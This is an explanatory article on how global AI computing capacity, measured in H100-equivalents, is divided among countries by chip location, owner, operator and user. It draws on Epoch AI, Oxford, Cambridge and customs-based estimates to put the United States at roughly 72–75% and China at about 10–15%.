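# How the world's AI computing power is divided among countries, by location and by owner

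## What AI compute is and how it is counted

AI compute is the total computing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. These chips sit in data centers, and some countries have far more of the chips than others. A country's share of the world total depends on whether chips are counted by location, owner, operator or customer, since these may all be in different countries. The share also depends on the unit of measurement and on an estimate of the world total, both of which are less settled than the published percentages suggest.

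### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does very large amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei also design their own chips, called TPU, Trainium and Ascend respectively. At full load, one of these chips uses roughly a kilowatt of electricity, about as much as a microwave oven. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, the research institute that produces most of the published figures on this subject.

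Training produces a model by running enormous quantities of data through chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step, often for weeks or months. No single chip could finish the job in a useful time, so developers split it among thousands. These chips must continuously exchange intermediate results over very fast cables, which is the main reason for putting them in one place. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a survey of more than 500 systems, found that the largest in 2025 held over 100,000 chips and drew as much power as a medium-sized city. According to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, an estimated 40% of the growth in computing used for training comes from using more chips, and the rest comes from longer training runs and better chips.

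Running a finished model is called inference. Each answer takes little computing compared with a training run, but a popular service has to answer hundreds of millions of people. An operator can spread this work over many sites. The same chips can be used for both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

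### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count of them to mean a great deal. The usual remedy is to convert every chip into a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* comes to this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

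"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. AI work tolerates less precise numbers, which chips process faster. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so one million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at perhaps 1,500 to 1,600 trillion, which makes it about 0.77 of an H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei made about 600,000 of them in 2025, or about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

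The ratings give a chip's speed on paper, but a chip with fast arithmetic may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or neighbouring chips, especially during inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Two countries with equal totals in H100-equivalents could therefore differ considerably in how many agents they can run if one has newer chips.

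### Megawatts, dollars and buildings

Governments and companies usually announce the size of data centers in megawatts or money rather than H100-equivalents, and neither converts to H100-equivalents at a fixed rate. The table gives the conversion rates for seven chips, calculated from the unit counts, power ratings and prices that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | per megawatt of chip power | per $1 million of chips |
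|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,430 | 40 |
| Nvidia A100 (older) | 0.32 | 790 | 26 |
| Nvidia H20 (for the Chinese market) | 0.15 | 370 | 12 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 2,440 | 230 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1,350 | 170 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 880 | 24 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 1,100 | 39 |

A megawatt of Google's chips provides almost three times as much compute as a megawatt of Huawei's 910B. Ranking countries by electrical power would therefore overstate the compute of those with older or less efficient chips. Compute per unit of power also changes over time within a single company. OpenAI's data centers had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Compute per gigawatt thus rose from roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents to 900,000.

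An announcement of "one gigawatt" of AI computing power can refer to the chips alone or to the whole data center. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly statistical survey, estimates that the world's AI data centers had a capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The chips account for only 11.8 gigawatts, and cooling, networking and other equipment account for the rest. The total was calculated by multiplying the chip figure by an assumed factor of about 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that average power use at large AI data centers is typically 60–80% of capacity.

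Spending is also a poor measure of compute, because chip prices vary widely. Amazon pays around $4,000 for a Trainium2, because it designs the chip itself, while an H100 costs more than $20,000. The Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's speed, so a million dollars buys about four times as much compute in Amazon's chips as in H100s. A ranking by spending would therefore understate the compute of a country whose data centers use chips designed by their owners. Headline investment figures also include other costs, such as land, buildings and power supply. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips from four major designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. Total capital spending on AI is approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. The years differ, but most of the gap comes from chipmakers' margins and spending on things other than chips.

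The number of data centers in a country is the worst measure of its AI compute. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China. These counts include data centers without AI chips, and Stanford HAI cautions that they don't reflect size, computing capacity or use. AI compute is concentrated in far fewer places. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Even these sites vary widely in size, though each counts as one data center. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, while a Microsoft site called SAT14 had about 45,000.

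### Stock, additions and plans

Much of the confusion in public comparisons comes from mixing three quantities. The installed stock is all the AI compute in place on a given date. Additions are the compute that buyers acquired during a period, such as a quarter. Planned capacity is compute, or the electrical power for it, that a company has announced or is building but cannot yet use.

A country's share can look quite different depending on whether one counts installed, recently bought or planned compute, because the stock grows so fast. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute that existed at the end of that year had been bought within the previous twelve months. A country that buys little for a year or two loses most of its share even if it keeps all its chips running. Planned capacity varies even more. Meta's Hyperion data center had no AI compute running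 in the spring of 2026, but Epoch AI projected that it would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, almost five times as many as the largest site operating that spring. Estimates of a site's past capacity can be off by about a third. Projections also depend on construction schedules, and delays are more common than early finishes.

Estimates of the stock are usually based on sales, which creates a further gap between the chips counted and the chips in use. A chip that has left the factory can take weeks or months to install. Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation or use, and does not subtract those that owners have retired. The installation delay affects the count more than the retirements, which probably matter little because old chips are now such a small part of the total.

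### The world total

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so You and colleagues estimate the world total indirectly. For Nvidia and AMD, they divide revenue by average prices. For Google, they start from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs. For Amazon, they start from two very large data centers with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them, and assume that these hold about half of all Trainium2s. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. In most of the resulting intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, which makes the total more reliable too, since Nvidia accounts for over 60% of it.

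The published totals look inconsistent at first sight:

- Epoch AI's first release, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January 2026, gave more than 15 million H100-equivalents.
- Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million for the end of 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from May, gives around 20 million sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

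The differences have fairly ordinary explanations. Stanford's figure comes from Epoch AI's data, so it is not an independent check. In its series, the total rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, almost certainly because the fourth quarter's sales had not all been counted yet. The range of 12 to 16 million depends on whether chips start operating two quarters after sale or one. The 20 million H100-equivalents match the 20 million chips mentioned earlier only by coincidence, because weak old chips and strong new ones average about one H100 each.

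The best dated figure for the stock is therefore Epoch AI's 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through the end of 2025. That figure is now almost a year old, and the stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

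Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents. As a rough extrapolation, if sales then grew by 25% each quarter, the world total would have passed 30 million by the end of June 2026 and reached about 40 million by the end of September. Epoch AI reported in November 2.6-fold growth in a year, which would take the total from 16 million at the end of September 2025 to about 42 million a year later. Shipments of Google's chips lend this some support, since Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of everything that had been sold by the end of 2025. So a report from August 2026 that implies a world total well above 20 million need not contradict the figure from May.

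### Who owns the chips

Most AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. These companies use some of their chips for their own products, and all but Meta rent out much of the rest.

Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known, and its customers include hyperscalers. Epoch AI, for example, lists CoreWeave as the owner of a data center called Helios and Microsoft as its user. State-backed firms, such as G42 in Abu Dhabi, buy chips with government money or support and may also rent them to foreign developers.

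The companies best known for AI models often own little of the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, owns large data centers, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that government laboratories and universities once held a much larger share of the world's AI supercomputers than they do now. El Capitan, the American government's supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each equivalent to almost exactly one H100. Its computing power is roughly equal to that of the small Microsoft site above and about a fifteenth of New Carlisle's.

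## Ways to assign a data center to a country

The Helios data center is in Texas, and both its owner, CoreWeave, and its user, Microsoft, are American, so it counts as American by location, owner or user. For other data centers, the land, chips, staff and customer can come from four different countries, so a country's share of the world's AI computing power can be calculated in four ways.

### Site, owner, operator and user

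All four shares have the same form, and only the rule for assigning chips to countries differs:

share of a country = 100 × (H100-equivalents assigned to the country ÷ H100-equivalents in the world)

Site share assigns each chip to the country where it is located. That country's government can inspect the building, close it or cut its electricity. International law lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory, and governments commonly rely on this principle for data centers, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States. Location also matters for the local power grid and for services that need very quick replies.

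Owner share assigns each chip to the country where its owner, a company or a public body such as a national laboratory, has its headquarters. The owner decides whether to keep, rent out or sell its chips, and where to put new ones. Owner share therefore shows which countries' organizations have the assets and will probably decide where the industry expands.

Operator share assigns a data center to the home country of the company that runs its chips from day to day. This company admits customers, maintains the systems and can see how much computing each customer uses. It can also cut a customer off, which an owner without its own staff on the system can't easily do. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty, which rests on jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on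 it. An operator's home government may also claim authority over the company's activities abroad.

User share assigns computing work to the country of the developer or cloud customer it is done for. One chip may work for several customers in a day, so this measure divides its capacity among them. The user is the organisation that rents or runs the chips for its own purposes, not the person who uses the resulting service. When somebody in Berlin asks ChatGPT a question, the work counts as OpenAI's and is assigned to the United States. Epoch AI likewise includes inference in a developer's compute use. Of the four measures, user share comes closest to showing whose AI models the chips train and run.

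### An example with 100 units

Suppose that the world has 100 units of AI compute, in five places:

| Units | Site | Owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | United States | American | American | American |
| 10 | United Arab Emirates | Emirati | American | American |
| 10 | Malaysia | Malaysian | Malaysian | Chinese |
| 15 | China | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| 5 | Germany | American | American | German |

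Adding up the units for each country gives these shares, in percent:

| Country | Site | Owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 65 | 75 | 70 |
| China | 15 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| United Arab Emirates | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Germany | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The numbers are invented, but each row has real counterparts. The United States leads China by five to one when chips are counted by operator, but by less than three to one when the same chips are counted by user. The United Arab Emirates has a tenth of the world's compute by site and by owner, but none by operator or user. Germany has none by owner, but German companies use as much compute as the chips in Germany can provide.

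Published figures for China often leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, like the Malaysian row in the example. The "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips sold to companies based in mainland China and excludes what those companies rent from foreign clouds. Epoch AI's separate estimate of smuggled chips also excludes rented computing power, because it counts only chips physically moved into China. Renting abroad is generally legal under American export controls, with some restrictions. In the example, Epoch AI's owner figure for China would be 15, which is two-fifths less than the computing power available to Chinese developers.

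Writers also sometimes present a country's share of computing power by location as the share it controls. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States contained about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, and China 15%. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, writes that the United States "controls 75% of global AI compute" and gives 15% for China. The matching numbers suggest that CSET's figures also measure location. Yet *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which reports the same split, warns that a system's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it, because many customers connect remotely. The share under American control might be larger or smaller than 75%, depending on how much compute American companies run abroad and what "control" means.

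No one has complete data for any of the four. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks who owns the chips, but not who uses them or where they are. Operators are harder to trace. Richardson and colleagues could not identify one for 53% of their projects, which made up 36% of the investment value. Epoch AI estimates use for five developers, all American or part of American companies. Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 30% of everything sold by then. The rest went to many other users, including the advertising and search systems of those developers' parent companies, and no public source divides all of it by country.

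### The Oxford census

The best-known attempt to separate these questions comes from three researchers linked to the University of Oxford. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), split the idea of a country having its own compute into three levels:

- how much AI compute is on the country's territory
- the nationality of the companies that own the data centers
- the nationality of the vendors whose chips power them

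Territory corresponds to site share. The provider's nationality combines owner and operator, which is reasonable for large public clouds because they usually run the chips they own. It works less well when, for example, Microsoft rents capacity from a neocloud and rents it out again. None of the four shares corresponds to the chip vendor's nationality, which concerns future supply. If a vendor's government stops exports, a country can keep running the chips it has but can't easily replace them or add more.

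The researchers applied the framework to nine public clouds with about 70% of the global market. These were Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the much smaller Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. They went through the providers' websites and customer interfaces and recorded which AI chips each "cloud region" offered. A cloud region is a cluster of large, interconnected data centers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were spread over 33 countries, and only 24 of the countries had chips suitable for training. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 countries, and also the breakdown by provider. Together the two accounts give:

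| Cloud regions with AI chips | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| By nationality of provider | 87 | 39 | 6 | – |

The American share of regions rises from 20% when they are counted by territory to 66% when they are counted by provider. At least 61 of the 87 regions run by American providers must therefore be outside the United States. China's share rises from 17% to 30%, while Europe's falls from at least 20% to under 5%. Concentration is even greater among chip vendors. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the Oxford data, puts American chipmakers' share above 95% and lists the United States and China as the only countries with domestic suppliers.

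If sovereignty requires data centers on home soil under a domestically owned provider, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. The researchers point out that their choice of providers partly produces this result. The nine providers include no Korean or Indian cloud companies, so none could appear in the table. The dash in the last column therefore doesn't mean that other countries have no cloud companies.

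Like a plain count of data centers, the census doesn't measure size. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that the census records whether a type of chip is available at a location but not how many there are. It also omits private clusters and all of Meta's compute, since Meta has no public cloud. This explains how the United States can have 20% of the regions and about three-quarters of the cluster performance. The census is good evidence of where a customer can rent AI chips and from whom, but poor evidence of any country's share of computing power.

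### Which countries lean to American or Chinese clouds

In *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (2025), the same three researchers, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, looked more closely at this choice. They used an earlier census of the six American and Chinese providers, from October 2023, which covered cloud data centers with or without AI chips. They counted "availability zones", the groups of data centers into which a provider divides a region, in 37 countries other than the United States and China. The average country hosted 5.9 American zones and 2.6 Chinese ones. The American share averaged 64% but ranged from zero to 100%.

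They then tested three explanations for the differences. If commerce decides, clouds should follow trade, and countries that import more from China should have more Chinese data centers. If the two powers push their infrastructure onto others, countries in conflict with China might have more Chinese data centers, since a government can combine military and economic pressure. The researchers cite an Alibaba data center in Manila, built with Chinese government sponsorship while Chinese and Philippine ships clashed at sea. If host governments choose for themselves, countries in conflict with China should have fewer Chinese data centers.

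The data supported the trade explanation and the idea that host governments choose which providers to host. Countries that imported more from one power hosted more of its cloud infrastructure, and countries with a history of conflict with a power were much less likely to host its providers, even after accounting for trade. The analysis covers only 37 countries at a single date, so it can't establish cause, but it weakens the view that host countries are passive recipients. Richardson and colleagues found a similar divide in their project data, where American operators were common in the Americas and Europe, and Chinese operators were concentrated in parts of Africa and South Asia.

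Lehdonvirta and colleagues also describe an older network, undersea cables, in which location and ownership were distributed differently among countries. Groups of national telephone companies built the first fiber-optic cables, so many countries shared the ownership, but nearly all the cables came ashore at a few places in the United States and Britain, where those two governments could tap the traffic. Since about 2010, single hyperscalers have increasingly built their own cables. The landing points have spread out and the ownership has become more concentrated, which gives the companies' home governments more influence. The 61 or more American cloud regions outside the United States are similarly spread out in location and concentrated in ownership.

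### Headquarters and production in the Cambridge report

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), published by the University of Cambridge, extends the distinction to the whole supply chain. It divides the chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design to data center capacity, and assesses 47 countries and territories on each one. A country is a "headquarter territory" for an element if a company based there supplies it, and a "production territory" if the work takes place there.

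The two lists can differ a lot. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one of these involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while Vietnam's territory hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. A data center's production territory is the country where it is located. Its headquarter territory can be the owner's country or the operator's, depending on which company is treated as the supplier. The report can't be used to calculate countries' shares, because Liu and Turobov record a country's presence in an element once, regardless of the number or size of its companies there.

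They say that neither location nor ownership alone establishes government control. Even both together may not be enough. In the Emirati row of the example, the chips are in the Emirates and an Emirati company owns them, but an American company runs them for American customers. Legal claims don't establish control by themselves either, according to Richardson and colleagues. Several governments may claim authority over one data center, and whether a claim works depends on enforcement, existing agreements and how far the company cooperates. Some lawmakers have started to combine the tests. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty with different requirements for European ownership and location, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*.

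### Hard cases of ownership

Owner share depends on who owns each chip, which is not always clear. Epoch AI, whose estimates are the main source for this share, tries to identify the company that controls the compute rather than applying a strict legal or financial test of ownership. It warns readers not to use its figures to value anyone's assets.

How a joint venture's computing power is divided among countries depends on how ownership is counted. Suppose that the Emirati owner in the example sells a half stake in its ten units to an American company. Dividing the units by equity gives the United States a total of 70 and the Emirates 5. Assigning all ten to the partner that manages the venture gives 75 and 0 if that partner is American, or 65 and 10 if it is Emirati. Epoch AI attributes some jointly owned compute to the technology company alone, including some of the data centers of xAI,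 now part of SpaceX. It notes that Meta's Hyperion will also have outside owners. Often the formal owner is a special purpose vehicle, a company created only to hold and finance one project. Its registered address is weak evidence of who decides what the chips do.

The distinction between owning and renting is also less clear than it appears in the figures. Meta counts as an owner of a site that it shares with investors. Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1 but doesn't count as an owner there, because Epoch AI credits rented compute to the company that provides it. When all the parties are American, the choice of whom to credit affects the totals for companies but not for countries. If an investor were Emirati or a tenant Chinese, it would affect the national totals too.

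Chips in another company's building count toward the chip owner's share, because the shares measure computing power rather than real estate. Oracle, for example, leases its data centers and spends the "vast majority" of its capital budget on computing equipment, as Epoch AI reports. The landlord still controls the power supply and entry to the building, which complicates operator share more than owner share. Richardson and colleagues count a company as an operator if it either runs the data center or provides cloud services in it, so one project can have two operators from different countries. For operator shares to add up to 100%, each project must be assigned to one operator, and the company that controls access to the servers is the better choice for most questions about AI.

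Some data centers involve a longer chain of companies. For a planned phase of the data center at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI quotes an expectation that Oracle will lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which will rent it to OpenAI. The developer Crusoe is involved too. Nvidia also often sells chips through server manufacturers and distributors, so the country on its invoice may be neither where the chips end up nor where their owner is based.

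A company that buys chips with a loan still owns them, though it may pledge them as collateral, and Epoch AI counts them as the company's own. If a Japanese bank had financed the ten Malaysian units, they would still be Malaysian. The bank could take them, and perhaps sell them, only if the borrower stopped paying. The owner share might then shift to another country while the chips stayed in place.

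Subsidiaries can shift larger amounts from one country to another. If the American company in the example holds its five German units through a German subsidiary, counting by place of registration would lower the American owner share from 65 to 60. Counting by ultimate parent avoids this. It also prevents a Chinese developer from being counted as Singaporean because it rents chips through an office in Singapore. Among users, the choice matters a lot for Google DeepMind, which has its head office in London and its parent company in California. Epoch AI's central estimate of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1 million to 2.5 million. Counting DeepMind by its own headquarters would give the United Kingdom a user share equal to about 8% of all the AI compute sold by then.

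A company's investors may also be based outside the country where it has its headquarters. Nebius, a neocloud whose shares trade in New York, has its headquarters in Amsterdam, so its chips count as Dutch whoever holds the shares. If compute were divided by shareholding, a Norwegian pension fund that owned 1% of Amazon would credit Norway with 1% of Amazon's chips, even though the stake would give Norway no control over them. State backing doesn't establish who owns a project either. Projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which governments outside the United States support or facilitate, made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of them.

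Investors affect which country a company is assigned to when one of them controls it. Raxio runs data centers in several African countries. Richardson and colleagues list it, together with the investment group Roha, as American, presumably because Roha founded Raxio and is based in the United States. A count by operator that followed this listing would assign Raxio's African data centers to the United States.

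## Shares by location of the chips

About 72% of the AI compute that buyers have acquired since 2022 is in the United States, about 10% is in China, and the remaining 18% or so is in other countries. China's share includes the chips that Chinese companies make themselves. These are the most recent estimates, and they come from the AI Chip Imports explorer, a database that Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz released in October 2026 and that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises.

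Researchers made earlier estimates by adding up the individual data centers they could find. Melito and Juniewicz started from trade and production data instead, so their approach can cover chips in buildings that no outsider has identified. This matters most for China, where companies disclose little about their data centers.

### The customs method

AI chips suit this approach because nearly all the advanced ones pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the finished silicon to its memory and mounts both on a base that fits a circuit board. A Taiwanese press report on the database, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US alone has over 70% of the world's AI computing power and is pulling further ahead of China") (何, 2026), describes this bottleneck as the basis for tracing the chips. The chips leave Taiwan as exports, and every border they cross should produce a customs record.

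For each country, the calculation has this form:

AI chips that stay in the country = imports − re-exports + domestic production

Re-exports are imports that leave again for another country. Domestic production matters mainly for China, since a Huawei chip in a Chinese data center may never have crossed a border as a finished product. The analyst must then convert these trade and production figures into compute, because customs officers record the value, weight or number of goods but not their speed. A country's share by location is its compute divided by the world total.

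Suppose Taiwan exports 90 units of AI compute, 50 to the United States and 40 to Malaysia. Malaysia installs 15 and sends the other 25 on to the United States. China makes 10 units at home. The United States then has 75 units, Malaysia 15 and China 10. Raw import figures would add up to 115 units, although only 90 left Taiwan, and would show 40 for Malaysia and none for China.

Published import statistics are a misleading guide to AI compute in the same way. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* lists Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea as the leading importers of processor chips in 2023, with more than half of the world's $304 billion in imports between them. Hong Kong ranks first and the United States well down the list, but Hong Kong is a trading hub that re-exports much of what it imports. The category also covers processors for phones, laptops and cars, many of which Chinese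 factories export again inside finished products.

The United States looks small in those statistics partly because many AI chips arrive there inside finished servers, which have a separate customs category. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of goods in that category, computer processing units, entered the country in the first half of 2026. Importers paid almost none of the 25% duty that the American government put on some advanced chips in January, because goods for American data centers are exempt.

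### Where customs records mislead

Server assembly causes much of the difficulty. A chip may travel from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico or Malaysia, where workers build it into a server, and then to the data center. Subtracting only re-exported chips overcounts the factory country's compute, because it misses the chips that leave inside servers. Subtracting the full price of exported servers undercounts it, because the price also covers memory, networking and cooling, and some servers contain no AI chips. The analyst has to estimate how much of each shipment's value consists of AI chips.

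The exporting and importing countries can also record very different amounts for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. Whether the other $3.2 billion of servers counts toward Malaysia's share or China's depends on which country's records are used. If all of that money had been spent on H100s at about $25,000 each, the difference would be roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents, which is only about 0.6% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 but would be a large amount for Malaysia.

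Smuggling as a whole could affect China's share more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock. If the customs data included none of these chips, China's share would be about 13% rather than 10%. The data probably include some of them, since the Malaysian case suggests that some appear in China's own import records.

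Converting money to compute can introduce larger errors. At the prices given earlier, a billion dollars buys about 40,000 H100-equivalents if spent on H100s, about 170,000 if spent on Amazon's Trainium2, and only about 12,000 if spent on H20s, the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. Applying one average price to every country would therefore overstate China's share and understate the American one, since the companies that design their own cheap chips are mostly American. An analyst also needs evidence of which models each country buys, such as chip sales data.

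China's domestic production is also uncertain. If all the chips Huawei made in 2025 were Ascend 910Cs, the analysts' figures given earlier would amount to 150,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.8% to 3% of the world's stock at the end of that year. This uncertainty has a limited effect on China's share because Huawei is still a small producer by world standards. Epoch AI expects it to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

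A country's share of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is a good approximation of its share of the installed stock, apart from chips that have arrived but aren't running yet. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, chips from before 2022 made up less than 1% of the stock by the end of 2025.

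None of these problems seems large enough to change the order of the top two countries. Even with an error of three percentage points, the United States would still have more than five times as much compute as China. Estimates for countries with smaller shares are much less certain, especially where companies assemble or trade servers. For a country with 1% of the world's compute, an error of one percentage point would double its share or reduce it to zero.

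### Recent additions and the installed stock

The United States appears to have a larger share of new compute than of the existing stock. It acquired 78% of the AI compute added worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to 何. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, compared with 10% by performance. The 78% and 18% figures are less certain than the 72% and 10% in Epoch AI's own summary because they come from a single press report, which also wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington.

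The 18% is at least plausible. If China has 18% of the chips but 10% of the compute, its average chip would be about 56% as fast as the world average and about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. This fits what is known of China's chips, since the Ascend models and the H20 are all slower than the world average of about one H100. 何 attributes the gap to China's reliance on weaker models and to export controls.

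Hsiao's figure of $143.2 billion for imports allows a rough check on the 78%. At the sales growth assumed earlier, the world added about 11 million H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026, and 78% of that would be almost 9 million. Dividing this by the imports gives about 61,000 H100-equivalents per billion dollars, which is between the rates for H100s and Trainium2s, as expected for a mixture of Nvidia's newer chips and the hyperscalers' own designs. The check can't distinguish 78% from, say, 70%, because the imports also include ordinary servers and the world figure is an extrapolation.

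A 78% share of additions raises a 72% share of the stock only gradually, since the old chips still count. If the world's stock grows by a factor *g* over some period, the American share at the end is:

new share = (72 + 78 × (*g* − 1)) ÷ *g*

The 72 stands for the American part of the original stock, which is set at 100, and the second term for the American part of the additions. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the stock grows at the same pace, *g* is 2.5 after one year:

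(72 + 78 × 1.5) ÷ 2.5 = 75.6

After two years the share would be 77.0%. It would approach 78% but never pass it unless the American share of additions rose further. With slower growth of 50% a year, the share would reach only 74.0% after the first year.

If the 72% covers chips acquired up to June 2026, it already includes the high American share of chips added in the first half of 2026. If the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 11 million were added in that half-year, the American share at the start of 2026 would have been about 69%.

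### Counts of known clusters

Until the customs estimate appeared, the usual figures were about 75% for the United States and 15% for China as of May 2025. These are shares of the total performance, not the number, of GPU clusters in Epoch AI's database, which is the basis of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Researchers compiled the database from public information about individual systems, and it covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI compute.

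Low coverage has little effect on the shares if the database includes the same fraction of each country's compute, but the shares are wrong if some countries publish more about their systems than others. If the database contained 20% of American compute, 10% of Chinese compute and 15% of the rest, the measured shares of 75%, 15% and 10% would correspond to true shares of about 63%, 25% and 11%. A difference in openness between the two countries could therefore halve China's measured share relative to the American one.

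The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and information on China's computing infrastructure is scarce. However, the customs estimate makes a very large undercount less likely. It doesn't depend on finding individual buildings, and it gives China a smaller share than the cluster data do.

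The American share is 75% in the cluster data and 72% in the customs data, but the two estimates use different methods, so the difference is not evidence that the share has fallen. The American share of additions, at 78%, suggests that it has risen. The lower Chinese figure could be partly real, since the world's stock roughly tripled during 2025 and China's purchases may not have kept up, but the difference in method could account for all of it.

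Later publications often repeat the cluster figures without adding new evidence, so the 75% found in several respectable sources is probably a single estimate. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), also reports that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. CSET's figures, mentioned in the previous section, show the same split.

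### Changes since 2019

The cluster database is still the best source for the history of shares by location, because it goes back further than the customs estimate. Its main finding is that the United States' share rose while those of older supercomputing powers fell, leaving Britain, Germany and Japan with only marginal shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes this to the dominance of large American companies in AI. The countries whose shares fell had often owed their position to publicly funded machines, which grew much more slowly than the companies' clusters.

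If a country had 5% of the world's AI compute and added nothing while the world's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, its share would fall to 1.5% after one year and less than 0.5% after two. To keep its 5%, it would have to buy 5% of all new chips every year. Its own stock would then more than triple annually, which is faster than most governments increase research budgets.

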